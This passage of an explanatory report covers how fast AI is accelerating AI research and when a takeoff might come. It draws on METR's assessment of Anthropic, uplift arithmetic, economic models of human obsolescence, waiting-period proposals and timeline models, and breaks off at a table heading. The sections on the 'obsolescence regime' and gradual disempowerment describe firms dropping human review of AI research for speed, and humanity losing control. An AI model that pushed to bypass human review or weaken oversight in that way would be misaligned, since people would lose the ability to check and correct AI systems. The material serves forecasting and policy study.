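METR measured how fast the models themselves were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

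The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of ability. METR compared how fast Anthropic's best scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen between March 2024 and then. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
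| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Scores rise about 29 points a year on the new trend, which implies about 15 a year on the old one, so the latest year brought nearly two years of progress at the old rate. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. News reports such as AP's (2026) described it more broadly as a finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

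Anthropic's unreleased models continue the steeper trend, which makes it much harder to explain the data by a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be explained that way. There could also have been both a jump and a smaller acceleration. When dprkay fitted a curve with both, the pace after the jump was 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one.

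The index may also miss some of what matters for research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which includes a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on this test, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. On AECI, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of the model Anthropic compared it with, which is less than a month's progress.

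METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derive the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* before moving their own forecasts earlier.

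METR found neither a bottleneck nor diminishing returns strong enough to stop progress from accelerating further. This is useful evidence about the next step but weaker evidence about later ones, because mild and severe compute shortages can be told apart only once labour has grown far more than compute.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It redacted most of METR's best evidence and the analysis of bottlenecks, saying that the details could help other developers speed up. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

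### Anthropic's own threshold

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for the dramatic acceleration threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company must observe or expect a rate of capability improvement twice the fastest one sustained before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that AI automating research is the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

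Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the threshold.

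In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has probably already crossed it.

### A rival explanation

The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused the change. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, uses the same index but looks at each company separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the speedup. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in this way in 2024, but it roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Since each company accelerated once, by a similar factor, Anthropic may simply have benefited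 from large-scale reasoning training later.

This would fit METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, because OpenAI's faster progress would already be part of the earlier trend. METR says the gap could also exist because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist about how the acceleration began, since it also thinks that something other than AI contributed in late 2025. They disagree about what keeps progress fast a year later. A new training method could speed up progress for a while, then yield diminishing returns once the easy gains were used up. METR believes that AI assistance is now the main cause of the fast progress, but its reasons are redacted.

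One public test is whether OpenAI's progress sped up a second time. Its researchers also had good coding agents by 2026, so if AI assistance were the main cause of Anthropic's speedup, OpenAI should have sped up again too.

### From a doubling to a tenfold uplift

Cotra concludes that if METR is right about the cause, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

The first step separates better algorithms, which are mainly what researchers contribute, from larger training runs. Suppose each used to provide half of the progress in effective compute. If total progress doubles while training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must provide three times as much as before. If algorithms used to provide two-thirds of the progress, the figure is 2.5 times. Cotra therefore estimates that algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 because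 the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain. This step assumes that a point on the index always represents about the same proportional gain in effective compute.

In the second step, Cotra assumes that research labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.5 × compute^0.5. To make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast with no extra compute, AI has to multiply labour by 4 to 9, the square of the speed-up.

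This is the weakest step, because METR is confident that training compute did not accelerate, but experiment compute could still have done so. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast and experiment compute has stayed on its old trend, the required uplift is 6.25. If Anthropic has twice as much experiment compute as the old trend would have given it, the required uplift is only about 3. Tadepalli's objection to METR's 80% figure also depends on the amount of experiment compute, which is unknown. But the required uplift is higher if labour is a poorer substitute for experiments than Cotra assumes, and with σ at 0.5, no amount of labour alone could make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast.

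The third step allows for research getting harder. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while Anthropic can still hire people only at about the old rate. AI's contribution must therefore keep growing to maintain the new pace. For example, suppose each year's worth of progress at the old rate doubles the labour needed for the next. After six months at 2.5 times the old pace, algorithms are nine months ahead of where they would have been, so the uplift must have risen from 6.25 to about 10.5. Cotra's own estimate is about 10, with a wide margin of error.

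Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from giving every researcher nine colleagues, because the colleagues would get in each other's way. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same acceleration by hiring more people, no matter how many.

Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12. This agreement provides some support, but self-reports have been too high before. Kwa's figure of 2.5 is far lower, although it covers only help with coding and predates the summer's models. Under Cotra's assumptions, an uplift of 2.5 would make algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, which is the low end of METR's range. The public evidence is therefore consistent with anything from a modest uplift to a very large one.

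Cotra is more concerned that the acceleration may compound, as each better model speeds up researchers further. If this continues, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

### How progress can double without sustaining itself

AI progress compounds only if each improvement helps later research by more than it makes that research harder. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure this in September 2026, before METR published its assessment. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of their own speed-ups, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. AI is speeding up AI research, but on these figures not by enough for progress to keep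 accelerating by itself.

The 15% reflects how much harder research gets as AI improves. Without help from AI, a company has to offset all of it with more staff and chips. If AI offsets 9 percentage points, staff and chips only have to offset the other 6, so the same growth in staff and chips can support about 15/6, or 2.5, times as much progress a year. But if that growth stopped, each further point would slow research by about 5%, and the pace would halve after about 13 points.

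The same arithmetic shows what other gains would do, assuming that staff and chips keep growing at their old rates:

| Gain in research productivity per point | Pace at which progress settles |
|---|---|
| None | 1 times the old pace |
| 7.5% | 2 times |
| 9% | 2.5 times |
| 12% | 5 times |
| 14% | 15 times |
| 15% or more | Keeps accelerating |

METR's doubling is therefore about what we would expect from a loop with half the strength it needs to sustain itself. Falling short of 15% isn't very reassuring, though. At 14% in the table, progress would still depend on new staff and chips, but one year would bring as much progress as fifteen years at the old rate.

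Even Cotra's tenfold uplift doesn't imply a self-sustaining acceleration. If AI provided no uplift before the latest year, when Anthropic's scores rose 29 points, the uplift grew by about 8% a point. If AI was already helping before then, it grew by less. This comparison is rough, because a point on Anthropic's version of the index may not equal a point on Epoch AI's, but it suggests that Cotra and Cunningham's team disagree less about the present than their conclusions imply. Cotra's extrapolation depends on the gain per point rising, and Cunningham and colleagues say there is ample evidence that it has been.

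The 9% estimate comes from engineers' reports, so it may be too high. The 15% threshold depends on how quickly AI research gets harder, which is as uncertain as r. If research gets harder half as fast as assumed, the threshold drops to about 7.5%, below the 9% estimate, and the loop is already strong enough.

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would reduce this uncertainty most:

- how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies;
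- how the companies divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI for research;
- what share of technical advances AI produces.

Knowing how spending is divided would also help settle the dispute over Cotra's second step, because it would show whether experiment compute has grown faster than before.

Even without those figures, the next year of benchmark scores will help show whether the gain has risen. If the gain stays near 9% a point and Anthropic's staff and chips keep growing at their old rates, the company's pace of progress should level off at about two and a half times what it was. If progress accelerates well beyond that, the gain has probably risen. This test needs benchmarks that can still tell the best models apart, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most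 relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

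## How far have people been replaced, and does the date depend on it?

AI has begun to speed up research at Anthropic even though people still do or closely direct most of the work. Chan and colleagues cite company figures showing that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Progress can therefore accelerate well before people become redundant. A singularity requires AI to be able to do every essential research task, because any that only people can do would eventually hold back the rest.

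Human obsolescence could cause a singularity or result from one, depending on whose work AI replaces. Replacing AI researchers would let AI improve AI without human researchers. Replacing accountants or drivers can help improve AI only indirectly, by bringing in money for chips and, eventually, for robots to make them.

### Researchers first, or everyone at once

Chan and colleagues think AI may take over AI research before most other work. The research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. A company that automates it gains an advantage over its rivals, and AI companies have better data on their own workflows than on anyone else's. If this is right, most people will still have jobs when AI takes over AI research, and mass replacement would result from an intelligence explosion.

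Replacing workers outside AI research affects the date partly through investment. AI companies can buy chips with investors' money for a while, but if training runs keep growing at the rates Epoch AI measured up to 2024, a single run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars within five years. American employees earn roughly $15 trillion a year. If AI companies collected a twentieth of that for work their systems did instead, they would have $750 billion a year to spend. Without such income, spending would probably have to slow. Replacing these workers therefore matters more the longer a takeoff lasts, and a software explosion that took only a year would hardly depend on it.

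The other route is physical production, which is slower. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who expect human-level AI soon also expect it to change the physical world slowly. To make the disagreement concrete, she imagines that AI takes over all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, robotics and industrial chemistry, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace they would then make each calendar year. If the answer is two, laboratories and factories still limit progress. If it is fifty, AI could greatly increase the supply of chips during the takeoff.

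### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what happens to jobs and wages once AI can do everything. He assumes that, for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can do what a person does, and that the total supply of compute grows without limit. AI doesn't immediately take every job, because chips may at first be so scarce that people are cheaper.

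He divides work into two kinds:

- *Bottleneck work* is work that growth can't do without. Output can't keep rising unless the economy does ever more of this work or values it ever more highly. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, advancing science and national security.
- *Supplementary work* is work that can stay at a fixed level while the economy grows. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

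Restrepo proves that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. People and AI do not permanently specialise as trading countries do, because the number of people is fixed while compute keeps growing. Any bottleneck left entirely to people would fall further and further behind, until using compute there raised output more than using it anywhere else. Some supplementary work can be left to people permanently, because nothing else depends on having more of it. Charles Jones's weak links are also bottlenecks, but Restrepo assumes that all bottlenecks can eventually be automated.

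If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the compute of all machines, H is the compute it would take to replicate all human workers, and A is the output from each unit of compute. Before this point, people and machines made each other more productive. After it, their contributions add up, and a worker earns what it would cost to do the same job with compute.

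For example, suppose an AI needs 25 chips for an hour to do an hour of a surveyor's work, and each chip rents for $2 an hour, so the surveyor earns $50 an hour. If the economy later has a hundred times as many chips, output is far higher but the surveyor still earns $50, because in Restrepo's long run the price of compute has stopped changing. Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H), which falls towards zero as compute grows. Pay is also limited in supplementary work, where people earn less than it would cost to replace them. If they earned more, AI would take over that work too.

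Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion brains perform about 10^26 to 10^28. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, puts the world's AI compute in 2025 at about 10^22. If that tripled every year, it would match all human brains after about 8 to 12 years, when labour's share would be one half. About four years later, labour's share would be 1%. However, a brain's processing power is a poor guide to how much compute an AI needs for a particular job, since language models already do some kinds of work with far less.

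A falling share of income doesn't necessarily make workers poorer. Restrepo shows that total wages end up at least as high as before AI. If they didn't, a group of workers could do better by setting up a zone that produces things without AI. This argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy. It also applies only to total wages, so some workers could still lose a great deal. When AI takes over the last task that only a particular occupation could do, wages in that occupation can drop suddenly.

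### Obsolescence without a singularity

Restrepo also lets AI take over science. The economy's growth rate is then the growth rate of compute multiplied by (1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find across the whole economy. If compute grows by 20% a year and β is 1, output grows by 40% a year. That is very fast, but output never becomes infinite, so people can become unnecessary for growth without a singularity.

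Two of the model's assumptions produce this result. The first is that compute grows at a fixed rate, whatever happens to output. If the economy instead spent a constant share of its output on chips, better technology would make the supply of compute grow faster and faster, and output in the same equations would become infinite at a finite date. Restrepo says that a growth explosion would require an exploding amount of compute.

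The second assumption is that the compute needed for each task eventually stops falling. Better algorithms then can't keep increasing the number of automated researchers that a chip can run, so the model rules out a lasting software explosion by assumption. Restrepo's model therefore shows that obsolescence alone isn't enough for a singularity, but it isn't evidence against the feedback loops that could cause one.

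Restrepo writes that AI "does not render human skills obsolete; it revalues them", since people would still earn wages. But he also says that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas in the future he describes, nobody would miss our work. That future fits the earlier definition of human obsolescence, even if everyone has a job.

### The objection from physical work

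Bara objects that Restrepo treats all work as equally open to automation. According to Moravec's paradox, tasks people find easy, such as seeing and grasping, can take far more computation than tasks they find hard, such as mathematics. Bara estimates that reasoning with a language model takes 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second, while handling objects dexterously takes 10^15 to 10^18.

If some essential physical work cannot be automated, workers keep a share of the economy's income. In Bara's version, their share equals the weight of physical work in production. If that weight is one half, workers keep half of all income, and 20% annual growth in compute adds only 10 percentage points to economic growth.

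This result assumes that the elasticity of substitution between physical and cognitive work is exactly 1. If it is lower, as Jones and Tonetti's work suggests, labour's share would rise towards 100%, and growth would be limited to the rate of improvement in the physical tasks.

If physical work is expensive but possible to automate, the objection is about timing. In Bara's numerical example, AI can take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. But the example assumes that the world's AI compute is 10^22 operations per year, while Bara's introduction gives 10^22 per second. A year has about 30 million seconds, so correcting the unit means there is enough compute for cognitive work from the start, and the wait for physical work falls from 92 years to about 6.

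The example also covers only half a million workers. For a billion, the wait would be about 44 years if compute grew by 22% a year, as Bara assumes, and about 8 years if it tripled every year. The need for computing power could therefore delay physical automation by years or decades. These figures leave out the motors, hands and factories that robots also need.

### What the labour market shows

Statistics from late 2026 show little sign that AI has replaced workers on a large scale. If it had, output per hour worked should be much higher. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reports in "Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent..." that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range of year-on-year growth over the past two years.

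Labour's share of US income has fallen, which is the direction Restrepo predicts. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, putting the year on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929 ("Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...", International Business Times, December 2026). However, a rise in profits unrelated to automation would also lower this share, and the measure leaves out the self-employed. AI could have contributed to the fall even though productivity growth is weak, because a firm that switches to AI when it costs the same as a worker gains almost nothing at first.

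"Goldman crunches the layoff math" (Fortune, December 2026) reports that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, rising to more than 60% in computing and publishing. These figures count firms rather than tasks, so a firm where a few people use a chatbot counts the same as one that has replaced its whole support department with AI.

Call centres should be among the first workplaces to shrink, because AI can already hold a conversation and look up an account. Revelio Labs reports in "After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking" (October 2026) that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, a fall of less than 2% a year. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots, though other causes may have contributed. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who move on find other customer service, sales or office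 jobs, usually for less pay. Employment is still growing in some places. "AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?" (The Straits Times, November 2026) cites the Philippine industry association's count of about 60,000 extra workers in call centres and related businesses in 2025.

None of this rules out very fast progress inside AI companies, which employ few people. If AI made 10,000 researchers ten times as productive, that would be like hiring 90,000 more, which is less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million US workers. Even if each produced as much as ten average workers, national output would rise by only about half a percent, and much of the gain wouldn't appear in the statistics until the companies sold something based on the research.

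The figures count against the idea that AI is replacing other workers as quickly as it is making AI researchers more productive. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect companies to use AI throughout the economy at about the time it can replace researchers. On this view, if Anthropic's researchers are several times as productive with AI, similar gains should soon appear elsewhere. If they don't, research is easier to automate than most work, other firms are slow to adopt AI, or the researchers' gains are smaller than they seem.

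The figures are also evidence against forecasts in which income from replacing workers already pays for most new chips. They are less relevant to Tom Davidson's forecast, which counts the tasks AI could readily take over, whether or not anyone has lost a job.

### The obsolescence regime

People could keep their jobs and formal authority and still lose their influence over decisions. Cotra uses the term "obsolescence regime" for a world in which anyone who refuses to rely on AI can't compete. In that world, a company whose managers insist on making decisions themselves loses customers to one that follows its AI's advice, and a country that keeps human commanders in charge risks losing a war to one that doesn't.

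The same pressure applies to AI research. Suppose one round of improvement takes 80 days of work by AI and 10 days for people to review and approve the result. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the round takes 18 days, and the review's share of it rises from a ninth to more than half. A rival that skips the review needs only 8 days. If the AI becomes a hundred times as fast, a company that keeps the review needs almost 11 days, more than 13 times as long as the rival, which needs less than one.

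Chan and colleagues warn that people who step back from research lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. Bringing back human review later could therefore be difficult, even if everyone wanted it.

Human judgment might stay valuable for longer than this implies. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) separates two kinds of research judgment. One is knowing whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which a company can check by running the large experiment. The other is knowing whether a better score means a more useful model, which is much harder to check and so harder to train AI to do. In the baseline model, AI improves at the second kind a sixth as fast as at the first, and it can do nearly all white-collar work by February 2029. If AI improves equally fast at both, that date moves to June 2027. The sixfold difference is an assumption, but the example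 shows how one remaining human skill could delay a takeoff by 20 months without preventing it.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI seizing power. David Duvenaud, who compared future human decision-makers to twelve-year-olds, is a co-author.

The argument is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. This gives people leverage beyond their formal rights, since they can strike, refuse to fight or stop buying. If AI can fill all these roles, institutions have less reason to take care of people. Changes in one part of society then weaken protections in another. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from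 AI companies may listen more to those companies than to voters, and the companies can use their profits to influence the law.

A common objection is that people would have AI on their side too. If AI systems faithfully serve their users, they could warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise against it. People would also still have property and votes. If the systems don't serve their users, developers have failed to make AI trustworthy, which is already a familiar risk. Kulveit and colleagues answer that faithful AI doesn't remove competition. Each company's AI may correctly advise it to replace its staff, even if people would be better off if no company did so.

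Restrepo's result about total wages seems to support the optimists, and he suggests distributing the income from compute widely. But his model assumes competitive markets and secure property rights, and the disempowerment argument is largely about whether those would last. The labour-market figures suggest that most people still have their economic leverage, so they would probably have some time to protect it by other means. The argument is weakest in its step from losing this leverage to losing control permanently, because that step depends on people failing to use their political power while they still have it.

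Gradual disempowerment could happen over decades as ordinary automation spreads, without a singularity or any speedup in AI progress. A singularity would mainly leave people less time to respond.

### Slowing the loop on purpose

If human review slows each round of improvement, people can partly choose the date of an explosion. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies.

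Amodei's proposal that most directly affects the date is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company couldn't use it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the period. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days as an experiment. Amodei rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and expects great benefits from the technology.

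In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in a takeoff model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The wait delays superintelligence by only 126 days because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The delay is longer than 60 days because slower research also delays every later AI model. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two, and 126 days is about a sixth to a third of that.

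A waiting period acts like the fixed delay that Li and colleagues added to the idea-production equation. Even a 14-day wait would therefore rule out a literal singularity, but growth could still be extremely fast. The last column applies Li and colleagues' result with Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β.

| Waiting period | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | Time for the orders of magnitude gained to double, eventually |
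|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days | About 1 month |
| 60 days | 126 days | About 4 months |
| 90 days | – | About 6 months |
| 9 months | – | About 19 months |

The nine-month case corresponds to a stricter rule that the AI Futures Project has considered. Under that rule, a company's AI research could use only models trained at least nine months earlier.

Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project reaches similar figures for the shorter waits in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. This is weak confirmation because both estimates come from the same group's model. Lifland also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's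 wording.

Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress. They disagree more about how long it will take to make AI safe than about what a waiting period does. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants a complete stop. He compares the situation to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where driving a little more slowly doesn't help.

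A rule of this kind could also have unwanted effects. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a wait that starts at 10 days and might rise to 90, but would let companies continue training in that time. If the rule also stopped training, companies would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. They would also accumulate better algorithms in the meantime, which could cause a sudden jump when training resumed. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favours.

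OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, rather than on how soon companies may use it. Companies could raise these limits only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. This could delay an intelligence explosion by years if the safeguards are hard to develop, but might not delay it at all if companies judge them ready in time. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, objects that limits that keep moving are not limits. This objection is fair if each company decides when to move its own limits, but too harsh if outsiders decide.

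The limits also need a measure of capability. OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan points out that this measure ignores the reinforcement learning that follows, so a company could do more of it and build a much more capable model while staying below the limit. He also thinks perplexity is easy to manipulate.

The effect of all these proposals depends on how many companies and countries take part. If only one company waits, its competitors can continue, and the date of the first explosion may hardly change. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can persuade others to adopt its safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. Legislation could bind every American company, but Lifland expects that making the risk very small would require a slowdown longer than the American lead over China. Delaying the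 explosion by years instead of months would then probably require an agreement between the two countries.

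## Why forecasts of the date differ by decades

Forecasters mostly look at the same evidence, but they predict dates for different milestones and extend the same trends along different curves. In the AI Futures Project's model, a 60-day waiting period delays superintelligence by about four months, but changing one uncertain number can shift the date of a much earlier milestone by two decades.

### Coding, then judgment, then acceleration

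The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) simulates a leading AI company whose inputs are compute, human researchers and the AI systems that help them. Some of its parameters come from data, and the project describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

The first stage ends with an *Automated Coder*, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. An AI meets this standard if the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. To estimate when this will happen, the authors guess the length of the coding tasks such an AI could complete, then extend METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches that length. They adjust the trend downwards because chips, staff and investment may grow more slowly, and upwards because AI will do more of the research.

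The second stage concerns what researchers call taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends with a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when it takes over coding, if its taste improves quickly as effective compute grows, and if a shortage of compute for experiments doesn't waste the extra coding.

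In the third stage, AI improves itself without people. The model's last milestone is superintelligence, defined as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. Whether progress accelerates by itself depends on a balance like the one r measures, but with better research taste in place of more researchers. In the median case, better taste alone isn't enough, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter. Compute also keeps growing, so AI can still reach superintelligence within a few years even when the feedback from better taste is weak.

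With Eli Lifland's parameters, the model put the Automated Coder in late 2030. His own median was mid-2032, because he allowed for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, had a median of late 2029. His intuition pointed to an earlier date, but he mostly deferred to the model.

### Five years from better modelling

The same group had published another model in April 2025, for its scenario *AI 2027*. With Lifland's median parameters and a time horizon that grows faster than exponentially, the old model predicted a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new one predicts it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the difference:

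| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it has fully automated coding | 2 years |
| The company's compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Progress depends on experiment compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates of other parameters, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

Most of this has little to do with new evidence about AI. The two-year item partly corrects an oversight in the old model, which didn't account for ideas getting harder to find. In that model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. A programming error also exaggerated how much AI would help along the way.

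These corrections made the forecast more credible, but they also show how uncertain such dates are. One group, using one set of parameters, moved its date by five years in eight months, mainly by reconsidering its equations.

### The shape of the time-horizon curve

Another source of uncertainty is one of the new model's 33 parameters, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), Thomas Kwa reports that this parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

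As an invented example, suppose AI needs 12 more doublings from the start of 2026, and the first takes five months.

| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | First 4 doublings | All 12 doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 17 months | 36 months | End of 2028 |
| The same | 20 months | 60 months | End of 2030 |
| 10% longer | 23 months | 107 months | Late 2034 |

After four doublings, the fastest and slowest paths are about six months apart, which is easy to mistake for measurement noise. By the twelfth doubling, the gap is six years.

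Slower growth in compute then pushes the later dates back further. Kwa's projection, which roughly follows the larger model's, has compute growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029 but only 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Another thousandfold increase in effective compute takes less than three years if it grows 13-fold a year, but ten years if it only doubles annually. If full automation doesn't quite arrive before the slowdown in a forecast, it can therefore come much later, which is one way a modest disagreement becomes a gap of decades.

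The argument for faster-than-exponential growth is theoretical. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon becomes infinite, which exponential growth can't achieve in finite time. But the argument doesn't show when growth would become faster than exponential. Kokotajlo calculated that purely exponential growth would delay his own date by five years, to 2034. A shorter doubling time of about four months, closer to the recent trend, would bring it back to 2030.

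In June 2025, the blogger titotal made a related criticism of the *AI 2027* model, that the starting time horizon, which is the part researchers can measure, hardly affects the forecast date. In the model's faster-than-exponential case, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last, so all the doublings together take ten times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes five months, AI reaches an infinite time horizon in 50 months, whether it can now do tasks that take an hour or only tasks that take a second.

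### A model with eight parameters

Kwa's own model does without time horizons. It has eight parameters and follows f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = logistic(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is software efficiency, L is human labour and C is compute. α and ζ (zeta) set how much labour and compute contribute, and β again sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The logistic function is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast AI takes over the rest.

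Labour counts for 1/(1 − f) times as much because people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, as at the lower end of Davidson's range. Kwa deliberately made three assumptions that delay automation: AI never takes over the last task, plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another, and capability doesn't grow faster than exponentially by itself. The assumption about how labour and compute combine brings automation forward, because it lets either substitute for the other more easily than in the larger model.

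METR's forecast includes neither superhuman taste nor a bending time-horizon curve, yet its median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032. Most simulations produce between 300 and 3,000 times as much research by 2035. These results make it harder to dismiss early dates as a product of the larger model's complexity.

The date depends most on β and v, but setting β at 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, moves the median only to 2034. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. Progress would hit a wall if growth in compute and staff slowed around 2030 while companies found no new designs and nothing else worth spending more resources on. This is a large exception, since many people who expect late dates expect something like such a wall.

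The ranges are also educated guesses, and Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model. The model is hard to test against past data because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

However, its simplicity makes it easy to update. In this model, labour uplift is 1/(1 − f), so an uplift of 2.5, Kwa's later estimate for Anthropic, means that AI does 60% of the tasks. Cotra's estimate of about 10 means that it does 90%. If effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, the rate Kwa assumes for early 2026, and v takes a middle value, a company at 60% in December 2026 would reach 99% in mid-2031. A company at 90% would reach it in mid-2029. The disagreement over how much AI helps researchers today therefore changes the forecast date by about two years, far less than the disagreement over the shape of the time-horizon curve does.

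### The 2026 revisions

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026, each time towards earlier dates.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
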